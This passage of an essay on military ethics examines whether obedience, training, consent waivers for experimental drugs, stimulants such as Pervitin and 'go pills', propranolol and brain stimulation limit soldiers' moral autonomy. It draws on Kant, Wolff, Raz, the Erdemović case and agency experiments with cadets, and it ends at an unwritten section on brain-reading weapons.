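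Better planning could not have solved one of the military's problems. Researchers may not expose volunteers to nerve agent to see whether a drug protects them, and Boyce (2009), in *Waiver of Consent*, expects the ethical impasse to last as long as such exposure remains unacceptable. That is why nobody knew how well the pills worked in people, but the army could have tested their safety on healthy volunteers without using nerve agent.

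Whether the waiver passes Pfaff's test of necessity depends on when we apply the test. In 1986, the Defense Department had a sustainable option that respected the norm: it could test the pills and work out how to ask for consent. By January 1991 it had nearly run out of time, and the waiver looked necessary. If we apply the test only at the last moment, an army can pass it by delaying. Pfaff sensibly concludes that planners should deal with these questions early, but that is a reason to say the waiver failed his test.

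Wolfendale and Clarke defend the waiver more wholeheartedly. They argue that soldiers already have to accept ordinary vaccines, medical examinations and dangerous training without being asked, so it is inconsistent to require consent only for experimental drugs. In their view, a volunteer who joins an army implicitly agrees to whatever its legitimate aims require, provided the army takes reasonable care to limit the risks. This agreement covers experimental drugs given as protection, but not experimenting on soldiers, as the US military did when it secretly gave some of them LSD in the 1950s.

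Their argument is strong against anyone who accepts compulsory vaccination but thinks every experimental drug is impermissible. It is weaker as a defence of these pills, because it depends heavily on the proviso about reasonable care. If an army has tested a vaccine, it can tell a recruit roughly what the vaccine will do to him. Keeping the pills in a warehouse for four years without testing them on healthy people is not obviously reasonable care, so the implicit consent may not extend to the pills.

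They also mention a botulism vaccine that the military gave troops in the same war. It too was experimental, and it was officially voluntary, but 88 per cent of the troops who received it said nobody had told them it was voluntary. The official policy suggests that commanders thought they could manage with some unprotected soldiers. The troops' answers suggest that a right to refuse is worth little in an army if soldiers aren't told they have it.

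Secrecy made matters worse. In 1996, a Pentagon spokesman said that the military had made a "conscious decision" not to tell troops about the drug, for fear of alerting Iraq to American defences (Government Executive). Open compulsion overrides a soldier's refusal, but a soldier who does not know what the pill is cannot make an informed decision to refuse it, or tell a doctor about it when he falls ill. On the possible-consent reading of the Humanity Formula, the secrecy is the clearest wrong. Fear of alerting Iraq was also a weak reason for it, since the FDA had already published its rule and lawyers were arguing about it in open court.

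The United States has since changed the procedure for waiving consent but kept the power to do so. Pfaff's 2018 text says that in 1999 the FDA withdrew permission to give the pills without consent, but Kessler's permission had lapsed long before because he had limited it to one year or the length of the operation. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent, Exception From General Requirements* (1999) records that the agency instead revoked the general rule of 1990. Under the rule that replaced it, the President makes the decision instead of the FDA's commissioner (The Pink Sheet's *FDA military informed consent rule back to drawing board*).

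### What the tests protect

Pfaff compares the waiver to John Rawls's principle that we should give up a good such as liberty only to get more of the same good. He says the Defense Department met this condition, because the drug would have saved more lives than it harmed if Iraq had used nerve agent. But the soldiers gave up personal autonomy for a better chance of survival. That may have been a fair exchange, but survival is a different good from autonomy.

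Moral autonomy was barely at issue in this case, because the drug does not easily enter the brain and nobody has shown that it made soldiers worse at deciding whom to shoot. A pill that did impair those decisions would expose a more serious weakness in the tests. Suppose it kept soldiers alive by making them fire at once at anything that moved. If we judge who is worse off only by the soldiers' chances of survival, every soldier gains, and Applbaum's principle would let a commander hand out the pill without asking them.

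To block this result, we have to count the loss of moral judgement as a harm to the soldier and include the people he might shoot among those who must not end up worse off. Pfaff's wording allows both, since Applbaum's principle covers everyone an action affects. But when Pfaff applies the principle to the pills, he compares only the soldiers' chances and requires neither. An army that took his third step seriously would also have to treat consent differently for such a pill, because a soldier can agree to risk his own health but can't agree on behalf of the family in the car.

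## Does military obedience already limit moral autonomy?

Armies restricted their soldiers' choices long before they had stimulants or targeting software. A recruit learns to carry out orders without weighing them, and he can go to prison for refusing one. If this already destroys his moral autonomy, there is little left for a new technology to erode. To judge what a technology adds, we should therefore compare the soldier who uses it with an ordinary soldier under orders, rather than with someone who is free to deliberate at length. Obedience restricts when and how a soldier exercises his moral judgement, but there is little evidence that it destroys his capacity to judge.

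### Kant's officer

Two of Kant's remarks about soldiers seem to conflict. In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), he writes that it would be very destructive if an officer on duty argued aloud about whether a command was suitable or useful. The officer must obey (8:37), but nobody may fairly stop him from writing as a scholar about the military's failings and letting the public judge. Kant thinks a state may restrict how officeholders use their reason in their posts, because some public business requires them to act passively, and he calls the officeholder a part of the machine.

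Eleven years later, in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he proposes that states gradually abolish standing armies, partly because hiring men to kill or be killed seems to use them as "mere machines and tools" of the state (8:345). He says this use is incompatible with the rights of humanity in our own person. He makes an exception for citizens who volunteer for regular training to defend themselves and their country. He also wants citizens to decide whether their state goes to war, since they will have to fight and pay for it (8:351).

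These remarks are mostly consistent, because they answer different questions. The essay on enlightenment is about what an officer should do while he holds his post, and *Toward Perpetual Peace* is about whether states should have such posts. Kant allows states to postpone the abolition of standing armies (8:347), so officers will still serve in the meantime. The officer in the essay doubts only whether a command is useful. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant requires obedience only in whatever does not conflict with inner morality (6:371). He also thinks a man ought to refuse when his prince orders him to give false evidence.

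But Kant says that a clergyman who finds his church's teaching contrary to religion itself would have to resign, and he doesn't mention this option for the officer. An ordinary Prussian soldier could not resign, and if he deserted, his comrades might have to flog him as he walked between their ranks. A man who may neither question an order nor leave is very close to the machine that Kant later complained about. Kant's position therefore works only if soldiers can refuse immoral orders and criticize the army publicly.

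### Can an autonomous person obey?

The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that nobody can be autonomous and also accept another person's authority. He defined authority as the right to command and to be obeyed. Obeying means doing something because somebody told you to, rather than because you think it is a good idea. But an autonomous person has a duty to decide for himself what he ought to do. Such a person may do what he is told, but never for the reason that he was told to, so he cannot recognise anybody's right to his obedience.

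Wolff imagines a passenger on a sinking ship who follows the captain's orders about the lifeboats because confusion would lead to deaths. He would do the same if another passenger were giving the orders and everyone was following her. He therefore complies with the captain without accepting his authority. Soldiers who reasoned this way would treat each order as evidence of what their comrades would probably do.

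Wolff also says that people who let others decide for them forfeit their autonomy but remain responsible for what they do. In our terms, they stop exercising their moral autonomy but keep the capacity for it. So even if Wolff is right, obedience does not excuse what a soldier does.

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, replies in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that obeying can be the best way for a person to act on her own reasons. Suppose a lieutenant has to lead her platoon through a minefield. An engineer who has mapped it orders her to stay to the left of a fence. She already has reason to keep her soldiers alive, and she is more likely to do so by obeying him than by trusting her own sense of the ground. Raz thinks that authority is legitimate in such cases and that the order should replace her own weighing of the route. If she merely weighed it along with her hunches, she would bring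 back the mistakes that the map was supposed to prevent.

Wolff could answer that the lieutenant is only taking an expert's advice, but armies also need authority where nobody is an expert. If two platoons must cross a road at the same moment, somebody has to choose the moment, even though any of several would do. Wolff would say that the lieutenant is then in the position of the passenger in his example. The dispute is then largely about what to call her behaviour, since both philosophers think she should cross on time and should judge whether the person giving the orders deserves to be followed.

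A soldier can obey most orders without reconsidering them and still refuse one that is clearly wrong, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Raz uses arithmetic to show that some mistakes are obvious without a full check. Someone who adds up thirty numbers may get a total that is wrong by thousands, and nobody will notice without doing the sum again. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total has none, anyone can see at once that the total is wrong, even though the error may be tiny.

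An order to fight in an unjust war is a harder case, because the injustice may not be obvious. David Estlund argues in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007) that a soldier may sometimes have a duty to fight anyway. He compares the soldier with a jailer who believes that a prisoner is innocent. If the trial was fair, the jailer should not release the prisoner just because he would have acquitted him. Likewise, if a democratic state has honestly and competently considered whether a war is just, the soldier should not substitute his own verdict, even if the state is mistaken. The argument does not apply to soldiers serving a dictator or a government that lied to gain support for the war, and Estlund does not extend it to grossly wrong orders.

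Jeff McMahan rejects even this limited permission. In *Killing in War* (2009), he argues that soldiers on the unjust side kill people who have done nothing to lose their right to life, since defending your country against a wrongful attack does not make you liable to be killed. Promising to obey their officers does not give the attackers permission to kill the defenders. The attackers may have excuses, such as fear or ignorance, but McMahan thinks these usually reduce their blame without removing it. Because so much is at stake and at least one side is in the wrong in almost every war, he expects soldiers to ask whether their own cause is just.

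McMahan has the better argument about the killing. The prisoner had a trial at which he could defend himself, but the people the soldier will kill had no say in the decision to attack them. A fair procedure among the attackers cannot settle what they may do to outsiders. Estlund is more convincing about what we can expect of the soldier, who often knows much less than his government does. But even Estlund's soldier has to judge whether the procedure was honest, so he must still use his own moral judgement after he enlists.

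### When the law expects a soldier to refuse

After the Second World War, many Germans on trial for war crimes said they had obeyed orders. The Nuremberg tribunal's charter ruled this out as a defence, though judges could consider it when deciding on a punishment. In 1950 the United Nations' International Law Commission summarised the law the tribunal had applied. Under Principle IV of that summary, an order does not relieve a person of responsibility "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

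It is unclear what makes a moral choice impossible. A soldier might know that an order is criminal but have a gun at his head, or he might be safe but unable to tell that it is criminal. The Rome Statute (1998), the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, deals with these cases in separate articles.

Article 33 covers the soldier who didn't know. He can rely on a superior's order only if he meets all three of these conditions:

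- he had a legal obligation to obey
- he did not know that the order was unlawful
- the order was not manifestly unlawful

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. A gunner who shells a clinic because his captain told him it was an ammunition store may have a defence, but a guard who shoots prisoners on command does not.

Song (2025), in *Legal Construction of Common Humanity*, argues that judges should consider what a soldier could perceive in his situation before they rule that an order was manifestly unlawful. In her view, military life weakens a person's capacity and will to think as an independent moral agent, and courts that ignore this risk scapegoating the people at the bottom of the hierarchy. Her approach seems fair when an order is ambiguous. But if judges took it too far, an army could excuse its soldiers' crimes by training them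 not to recognize crimes.

Under Article 31, duress can excuse a soldier who faces a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious injury, to himself or someone else. He must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat, and he must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he is trying to avoid.

The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had recently heard the case of Dražen Erdemović. In July 1995 Erdemović, a 23-year-old soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, received an order to help shoot busloads of Muslim men from Srebrenica. According to Erdemović, he refused at first, and his superiors told him that he could line up with the victims and die too. He then took part, and he estimated that he killed about 70 people. Later that day he refused to help kill some 500 more men held in a public hall, and nobody shot him for refusing.

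Erdemović pleaded guilty. In 1997 the tribunal's appeal judges ruled three to two that duress cannot be a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people. Two of the majority argued that the law should not encourage such killing, and that soldiers must resist threats more than civilians must. Antonio Cassese, one of the dissenting judges, replied that duress might excuse a soldier in the rare case where his victims would have died whatever he did. Erdemović would then have resembled Bernard Williams's Jim, except that his obedience saved only himself. The tribunal eventually sentenced him to five years in prison, treating the threat as a reason for leniency. The Rome Statute is closer to Cassese's view, since its Article 31 on duress makes no exception for killing.

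Erdemović's moral autonomy was intact. He saw that the killing was wrong, said so, and knew that he could refuse, though he would be killed for it. If he deserves less blame, it is because he lacked a fair opportunity to do right.

The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit that murdered Jews in occupied Poland, could not claim duress as Erdemović did. According to the historian Christopher Browning's study of the battalion, which French and Jack (2015) draw on in *Dehumanizing the Enemy*, some members asked not to take part in the shootings, and their superiors excused them. Most of the others did whatever their superiors asked. Browning attributes this partly to authority and pressure from comrades, and partly to years of propaganda that had taught them to see Jews as enemies and as less than human.

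### Eichmann's appeal to Kant

Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, claimed to have acted on Kant's principles. In *Distortions of Normativity*, Pauer-Studer and Velleman (2010) recount that he told his Israeli interrogator he had long since made "the Kantian requirement" his norm. He could quote the categorical imperative fairly accurately at his trial in 1961. Hannah Arendt, reporting on the trial, noticed that he was proud of having made no exceptions for Jews with influential protectors. He took this as proof that he had always done his duty and never followed his inclinations.

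Eichmann copied the form of Kantian duty but left out what the categorical imperative requires. Overcoming an inclination does not make an act right, since a person may also have to overcome pity to commit murder. Kant asks whether everyone affected could will the maxim as a universal law, and the people Eichmann deported could not. The Humanity Formula forbids what he did even more plainly.

Eichmann had also replaced his own reason with someone else's will, which Kant called heteronomy. According to Arendt's *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), he had come to understand Kant's principle as an instruction to act in a way that the lawgiver, Hitler, would approve. He partly admitted this when he told the court that he had stopped living by Kant's principles once he was told to carry out the Final Solution. He had consoled himself with the thought that he was no longer the master of his own deeds.

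Pauer-Studer and Velleman address a more general problem, which is that people can keep a sound moral principle and still do terrible things if they misdescribe what they are doing. They rely on the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman, who argues that Kant's test works only on maxims that mention the morally important features of an act. People learn which features are important from the community that raises them. Nazi propaganda described a defenceless population as an enemy in a battle for Germany's survival. Someone who accepted this could tell himself that his maxim was to defend his country, and would see nothing wrong with willing that everyone do the same.

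It is doubtful that Eichmann was confused in this way. The historian David Cesarani emphasises his ideological commitment, and Eichmann, on trial for his life, had good reason to present himself as dutiful. But the point still applies to armies. A soldier with excellent moral judgement may still shoot a farmer if everyone around him has taught him to call farmers in that valley "the enemy". He is acting on false information, and whether that excuses him depends on whether he should have known better.

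### Orders in the laboratory

In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, 65 per cent of participants obeyed an experimenter who told them to give a stranger fake electric shocks that they believed were real and dangerous. French and Jack point out that participants were much more likely to resist if someone who seemed to be another participant rebelled, or if a second authority contradicted the first. This suggests that many of those who obeyed could have refused.

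*Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) examines how obeying feels to the person who obeys. It measures the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. The measure is indirect because people who want to avoid blame may not describe this feeling honestly. The time between an action and its effect usually seems shorter when we act voluntarily than when somebody else moves our body, so a longer estimate should indicate a weaker sense of agency.

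The participants in the first experiment were female students, who worked in pairs. One of them, the agent, pressed a key, heard a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and estimated the delay. One key harmed her partner and earned the agent five pence, while another did nothing. In 39 of the 58 cases analysed, the harm was the loss of five pence, and in the other 19 it was a painful electric shock. In one part of the experiment the agent chose freely, and in another an experimenter stood beside her and told her which key to press. The partners then swapped roles, so everyone knew what the harm was like.

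Agents estimated the delay at 370 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. Their estimates under orders did not differ significantly from those they gave when the experimenter pushed their finger down on the key. In a second experiment, with 20 women, the averages were 366 milliseconds for free choices and about 425 under orders. Electrodes on the agents' heads also recorded a weaker brain response to the tone when they followed orders. These women rated how responsible they had felt at an average of 87 per cent for free choices, 35 per cent for ordered ones and 18 per cent when the experimenter moved their fingers.

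These results suggest that people who say "I was only obeying orders" are not always making it up afterwards. But orders lengthened the estimates whether or not they were orders to do harm, so the effect had little to do with morality. In the first experiment, every agent also made her free choices before receiving any orders, so practice or boredom might explain part of the difference.

To test whether soldiers would react differently, the same team ran a similar experiment with electric shocks on 38 first-year officer cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy and 39 civilian students, all men (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020, *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing*). The civilians again gave longer estimates under orders than when they chose freely, but the cadets' estimates hardly changed. When free to choose, the cadets seemed to have a weaker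 sense of agency than the civilians. It made no difference whether a captain in uniform or a civilian scientist gave the orders.

A second study compared 28 first-year cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets. The senior cadets had trained as officers for about five years and become lieutenants, and the privates had served for a similar time. The first-year cadets and the privates gave much the same estimates whether they chose freely or followed orders. The senior cadets' estimates differed between choosing and obeying in the same way as the civilians' had in the first study. The senior cadets' brains also responded more strongly to the tone than the privates' did, even when they were following orders.

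Caspar and colleagues suggest that taking orders all day makes free choices feel like obedience, and that training officers to answer for their decisions reverses this. It is an attractive idea, but the evidence for it is weak:

- The researchers tested different people at one time and did not follow anyone through training. In the first study, they tested the cadets at the very start of the programme, when the army had had little time to change them.
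- The cadets in that study were about three years younger than the civilians. In the second study, the senior cadets had master's degrees, while privates needed only an elementary school certificate.
- The researchers scored each man's estimates against his own average. This is a good way to find out whether he felt a difference between choosing and obeying, but a poor way to find out whether soldiers feel less agency than civilians overall.

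The researchers found that first-year cadets who stayed in the army had a weaker sense of agency than those who left. Dropout is therefore unlikely to explain the senior cadets' stronger sense of agency, which gives some support to the idea that officer training strengthens it.

### What a feeling of agency shows

Even a reliable measure of the sense of agency would not measure responsibility. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* gives the example of riding an unfamiliar bicycle, where you know that you are causing the movement but don't feel in control of it. If you then deliberately steer into someone, that feeling doesn't excuse you. Responsibility depends on what a person could understand and do, and the women in the first experiments understood their orders and knew which key would hurt. Caspar and colleagues say their finding does not legitimate the Nuremberg defence, because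 society can still expect people to resist evil.

Psychologists also disagree about whether the time estimates measure agency at all. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, repeated an experiment in which the delay between two events had seemed shorter even without an intentional action. If the appearance that one event caused the other is enough to shorten the estimates, a longer estimate may tell us little about how people experience their own actions.

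A better test of moral autonomy is whether soldiers can refuse. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025), Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues compared 53 Belgian officer cadets with 56 civilians. They explicitly told participants that following instructions was optional, because very few people had disobeyed in the earlier experiments. Each participant lay in a brain scanner and, in each of two sessions, received 80 orders to shock another person and 40 orders not to.

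The cadets disobeyed less often than the civilians, but every cadet refused to give a shock at least once, and six refused more than 90 per cent of the time. Five civilians regularly gave shocks against orders, but no cadet did. Cadets with a stronger sense of agency refused more often, though this does not show that their sense of agency caused the refusals. The comparison with civilians is not quite fair, because each shock earned five cents, which the civilians kept and the cadets had to give to charity. A cadet might have thought that a small shock was worth it for a good cause.

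The cadets' refusals show that military training had not removed their capacity to put another person's pain before an order. But their refusal rate can't tell us how often soldiers would refuse in a real army, where they are not told that orders are optional.

*Only giving orders?*, a 2018 study, tested whether commanders gain the sense of agency that their subordinates lose, and found no sign that they do. This is evidence against a reply an officer might make, that soldiers do not need to feel responsible because the person who gives the orders takes on the responsibility. Commander and subordinate may each feel that the harm was mostly the other's doing, even though both can be fully to blame for it in law and morality.

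### Training soldiers to fire without deciding

Soldiers can at least consider an order before obeying it. Peter Kilner, an American army officer who taught at West Point, worried that reflexive-fire training removes even this opportunity. In this training, soldiers practise shooting at human-shaped targets the moment they appear, until they no longer have to think about it. Kilner argues in *Military Leaders' Obligation to Justify Killing in War* (2002) that this makes soldiers more lethal by bypassing their moral autonomy, because they can kill without having decided to. He would keep the training but have officers explain to soldiers, before they fight, when and why killing is justified, partly so that the soldiers can live with what they have done.

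The language of training can have a similar effect. French and Jack describe how instructors taught troops to "neutralize targets" and avoided the word "kill". The soldiers concentrated on aiming and firing quickly, and were not asked to think about the person they would be shooting.

The American army changed its training after Brigadier General S. L. A. Marshall claimed that only 15 to 20 per cent of soldiers in the Second World War had tried to shoot the enemy. Marshall's figure is unreliable, though many writers have concluded from it that people deeply resist killing and that training has to overcome this resistance. He said that the figure came from interviews with infantry companies after combat, but the historian Roger Spiller reported in 1988 that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no calculations for it. An officer who had accompanied Marshall could not remember him asking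 who had fired.

Supporters of the idea also cite the American Civil War, where 90 per cent of the muskets recovered from one battlefield were still loaded and about half of the loaded ones held more than one charge. But a frightened man in a noisy battle might reload without noticing that his musket had failed to fire. Even if Marshall's figure were right, some of his soldiers may have held their fire because they were afraid or had nothing to aim at. We therefore don't know how much moral resistance modern training overcomes.

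Kilner's argument does not depend on Marshall's figure, since a drill can bypass judgement whether or not the soldier was reluctant. But people can exercise judgement without deliberating. A good driver brakes for a child before having time to think, and we give the driver credit for the habit. French and Jack similarly deny that training must override a recruit's moral integrity to be effective. They think soldiers must learn to temporarily set aside some natural moral responses while keeping the sense of right and wrong they use to judge whom they may fight.

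Whether a drill limits a soldier's moral autonomy depends on what it trains him to respond to. If every figure that pops up is a target, he learns to shoot at people. If some figures are holding a child or raising their hands, and he fails the exercise when he hits them, he learns to look first. After either drill, he might fire within half a second of seeing a man jump out of a car at a checkpoint, but only the second gives him practice in stopping when the man turns out to have his hands up.

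## How do drugs and brain devices affect a soldier's capacity for moral choice?

A pill can change how a soldier reacts within an hour, while drill takes months. A drug or device damages his capacity for moral choice if it makes him less able to recognise a reason to hold his fire, or to act on it. One that only keeps him awake or lifts his mood may leave that capacity intact, or even protect it, since he might otherwise be exhausted or terrified.

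### Pills to stay awake

In the spring of 1940, the German general Heinz Guderian wanted his tanks to reach the French city of Sedan before enemy reinforcements did. The crews would have to drive and fight for at least three days and nights without rest. Otto Ranke, a physiologist at the army's medical academy, prescribed them Pervitin, a brand of methamphetamine, and the army ordered 35 million tablets. The tanks arrived in time, though historians disagree about how much the drug contributed.

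Ranke took Pervitin himself and wanted doctors to limit and monitor its use, but the army mostly ignored him. Some soldiers became so jittery that they imagined enemies. Lukasz Kamienski's history *Shooting Up* describes an SS unit on the eastern front that had taken the drug for days. Its men fired at the slightest noise and had no ammunition left when the Russians attacked. Men in this state might have shot a family looking for shelter just as readily. They had presumably also slept very little, which can cause hallucinations by itself, so we can't tell how much of this the drug caused.

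Islamic State fighters took Captagon, an amphetamine that reportedly made them indifferent to their own deaths. Pfaff credits the drug with helping the group defeat larger forces in 2014 (*The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*). This is hard to verify because many Iraqi units collapsed for other reasons. Even if he is right, a fighter who doesn't care whether he dies may still fully understand that his prisoner wants to live. The Islamic State also planned and filmed many of its executions, so the drug is unlikely to excuse them.

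The best-known case involves dextroamphetamine, which the US Air Force gave its pilots as "go pills". On the night of 17 April 2002, Majors Harry Schmidt and William Umbach had finished a mission over Afghanistan and were flying their F-16s to meet a refuelling aircraft. Below them, Canadian troops were practising with live ammunition at Tarnak Farm, near Kandahar, and the pilots mistook the flashes for an attack.

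Air Force Magazine's *"Friendly Fire" Pilot Loses Appeal* (2004) collects its reports on what followed. Schmidt asked permission to fire his cannon. The controllers told him to stand by and make sure the target was not friendly. He then reported that artillery seemed to be firing at him, announced that he was "rolling in self-defense", and about five seconds later released a 500-pound bomb, which killed four Canadians and injured eight. Thirty-eight seconds after his announcement, a controller warned the pilots of friendly troops at Kandahar.

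The Air Force charged both men with involuntary manslaughter and assault, and each faced up to 64 years in prison. Umbach's lawyer argued that the go pills might have impaired their judgement (Lawrence Journal-World, *Pilots used pep pills before friendly fire bombing*). The lawyers said the Air Force routinely forced pilots to take them (Buncombe, 2003, *US pilots in friendly fire case 'were given amphetamines'*). But another defence lawyer, Charles Gittins, admitted he did not know whether the drug had affected the pilots' perceptions (Los Angeles Times, *Air Force May Have a Bitter Pill to Swallow in 'Friendly Fire'*).

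No court ruled on this defence. The officer who conducted the preliminary hearing recommended against a court martial, and in 2004 Schmidt agreed to let a general decide his case without one. The general found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him $5,672. Umbach received a reprimand and retired.

There were other possible causes. A Canadian board found that the pilots had not known about the exercise, and an officer who relayed their instructions had never heard of Tarnak Farm. American investigators found confusion about who was in charge of the squadron. They also concluded that other F-16 pilots would have climbed and left the area. To blame the pills, we would need to know whether pilots who had taken them made mistakes like this more often than equally tired pilots who had not.

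Schmidt's radio calls suggest that he could still think about reasons. He asked for permission, described what he saw, and appealed to self-defence, which would have been a good reason if he had been right about the threat. If the drug played a part, it more likely distorted his view of the danger or made him impatient than stopped him from caring whom he killed. Either effect could reduce his blame. But one pilot's possible reaction on one night is weak evidence that go pills damage moral judgement.

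### Wolfendale's argument

Wolfendale (2008), in *Performance-Enhancing Technologies and Moral Responsibility in the Military*, argues that some enhancements would make soldiers less responsible for what they do, and that armies should not use them. She first considers the objection that coffee and cigarettes also change how people think and feel, yet nobody considers a coffee drinker less responsible. To reduce responsibility, a drug therefore has to damage the ability to reflect on the options or to act on a choice, not just alter mood. A threat damages neither ability, since it works only on a person who can still reason.

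Wolfendale's main example is propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline. Researchers hoped it could prevent post-traumatic stress disorder by weakening the emotional force of memories. In one experiment, people who took it before encountering an upsetting story later remembered the details but responded to them with little emotion. In another, people who had taken it were less aware of negative information in a gambling task, which changed how they judged risks.

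Wolfendale connects these results with research suggesting that emotions draw our attention to what matters morally. A soldier who sees a child beside his target would normally feel alarmed before working out why. Without that alarm, he might see the child and still not treat her presence as a reason to wait.

The mechanism is plausible, but the experiments do not show that it operates in soldiers. Money lost in a game is not a moral reason, and someone who reacts weakly to a remembered story need not react weakly to a child in front of them. Many people take propranolol for heart conditions or anxiety, and we don't excuse them when they behave badly.

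A later experiment, however, gives some reason to doubt that propranolol makes people indifferent to harm. Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues reported in *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement* (2013) that volunteers who had taken the drug were more likely than those on a placebo to reject harming one person to save several, when they imagined doing the harm at close quarters. This doesn't prove that they judged better, since philosophers disagree about such cases. The drug's military appeal has also faded, because a 2014 Cochrane review found no evidence that it prevents post-traumatic stress disorder.

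Suppose a drug made soldiers brave, efficient and less likely to commit war crimes, but also took away their moral responsibility. Their commanders could offer to take the blame for anything that went wrong. Wolfendale replies that such soldiers would behave only as well as they were ordered and trained to, and commanders sometimes give criminal orders. Soldiers are legally expected to refuse these orders, so they must be able to recognise them. This is her strongest argument, and it applies to any technology that makes soldiers more compliant.

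### Whose act was it?

Wolfendale also argues that a soldier who kills on a powerful drug would find it hard afterwards to learn from what he had done or to make it part of his own life story, because he could feel only a bystander's regret. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander does not feel, and we would think him callous if he didn't. The drugged soldier could not feel this, Wolfendale thinks, because he would not see himself as the author of the deaths. She mentions a bomber pilot in Vietnam who was deeply ashamed because he felt as though he had only watched a film of the killing.

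But Williams's driver feels agent-regret even though he was not to blame for the child's death. A drugged soldier who learns that he killed three villagers might feel it too, even if the drug removed all his responsibility. Agent-regret depends on seeing a death as something one brought about, and people can see this without thinking they deserve blame. A drug threatens agent-regret when it dulls the feeling or erases the memory, which it can do without making anyone less responsible.

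It also matters when the soldier takes the drug. If he takes propranolol the morning after a shooting, it can't have affected his decision to shoot, so he deserves as much blame as before, though he may feel less guilt. This could harm his moral judgement in the long run if remorse would have made him more careful next time. But a man who relives the shooting every night may not be able to think clearly about it either. Wolfendale accepts that guilt can turn into an obsession with punishment, and she cites research in which soldiers recovered better when they could talk about the killing. A treatment that made it bearable to talk would serve her purpose better than leaving him in distress.

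### Is a calmer soldier a better judge?

Emotions inform moral judgement, as Wolfendale says, but they also distort it. Fear can make a soldier mistake a phone for a gun, and grief for a dead friend can make a whole village look guilty. Pfaff holds that drugs reduce a soldier's responsibility to the extent that they suppress fear or enhance aggression, but these two effects should not count equally. A drug that makes a soldier aggressive gives him an impulse he must control, whereas one that calms him may remove an impulse. A calming drug damages his judgement only if it also stops him noticing dangers or other people's suffering.

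Latheef and Henschke (2020) argue in *Can a Soldier Say No to an Enhancing Intervention?* that some enhancements would increase soldiers' autonomy. In their view, better memory, attention and vigilance would help soldiers make decisions under pressure, and so act on their own reasons rather than react to the stress of combat.

Personal autonomy is living by one's own reasons. An enhancement that improved a war criminal's memory and stamina would give him more of it and make him more dangerous. The same abilities help a soldier who is trying to do right, because he has to notice a child before he can spare her and remember that a building is marked on the map as a clinic. This kind of enhancement can help him notice and remember such facts, but it cannot make him care about them.

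Latheef and Henschke discuss devices that stimulate the brain from outside the skull, with magnetic pulses or weak electric currents. They cite laboratory studies in which stimulation improved working memory, learning, target tracking and threat detection. In 2017, the commander of the US Navy's special operations forces asked industry for technologies to improve mental performance, and mentioned brain stimulation. The company Halo Neuroscience had already tested its headset, which sends a current of two or three milliamps through the scalp, on Navy SEALs. Its chief technology officer, who had a commercial interest in the headset, described the results as promising. In laboratory tests, the headset made people more accurate at mental tasks but no faster.

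Other studies were less encouraging. One commercial headset made working memory worse. One kind of stimulation led people to take more risks in a game where they earn money by pumping up a balloon and lose the money if it bursts. Such boldness is dangerous in a soldier deciding whether a car is a threat, even though a commander might welcome it in other situations. The known side effects are mostly skin reactions under the electrodes, though there have been a few blackouts and seizures. Latheef and Henschke also quote critics who call today's methods of moral enhancement "blunt instruments" because their effects are not specific to morality. For example, a current that strengthens attention can help a soldier do whatever they want to do, whether or not it is moral.

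### Can a soldier say no?

A soldier who refuses a drug may face demotion or dismissal, whereas a patient can usually refuse treatment and go home. The person offering the pill may also be the one who writes the soldier's reports. Latheef and Henschke compare soldiers with prisoners, whom research ethics treats as especially vulnerable. The pressure comes partly from superiors and partly from comrades, who may soon learn of the refusal and think he has let them down. Soldiers also have their own reasons to ignore the risks. A German bomber pilot in the Battle of Britain said nobody would give up Pervitin over a health scare when they were "doomed to come down at any moment anyway".

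These pressures may make it hard for a soldier to refuse. Latheef and Henschke also ask whether he is entitled to refuse, and consider three reasons why he might not be.

One argument is that a soldier owes it to his future self, who would have better judgement, to accept the improvement. They reject this because the future self is still him, so turning down the improvement deprives nobody else of it.

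Another argument is that a soldier owes it to the people he might kill to accept an enhancement. Suppose he can choose between a rifle he likes and an unfamiliar one that is just as effective against the enemy but much less likely to hit civilians. He ought to take the unfamiliar one. If an enhancement would make him just as unlikely to hit civilians, it seems that he ought to accept that too. Latheef and Henschke find this argument fairly convincing for soldiers who make decisions about killing, provided that the enhancement reliably improves those decisions and has no serious side effects.

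The comparison between a soldier's equipment and a change to his brain is weaker than it looks, because he can put down a rifle at the end of the day but cannot be sure the change to his brain can be undone, even if the makers call it temporary. Even if he had a duty to accept the change, other people would not automatically have the right to force it on him, and the army could give the job to somebody else if he refused. In any case, the evidence on brain stimulation falls far short of what such a duty would require, so at present a soldier can refuse it without failing anyone.

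The last reason is that the soldier agreed to follow orders when he enlisted. Latheef and Henschke think this gives a volunteer less freedom to refuse a temporary device worn outside the body. The reason does not apply to conscripts, and carries much less weight if recruiters took advantage of someone's poverty or lack of education. They conclude that an army might sometimes compel a soldier to accept an enhancement, but should not simply set informed consent aside. It is hard to see how an army could do both, because forcing a device on an unwilling soldier overrides his consent, whatever safeguards it adds.

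Wolfendale concludes that, because of the same pressures, we cannot hold soldiers responsible for taking such a drug. If the blame then shifts to the army, the army has both a selfish and a moral reason to make it possible for soldiers to refuse.

### When a weapon reads the brain

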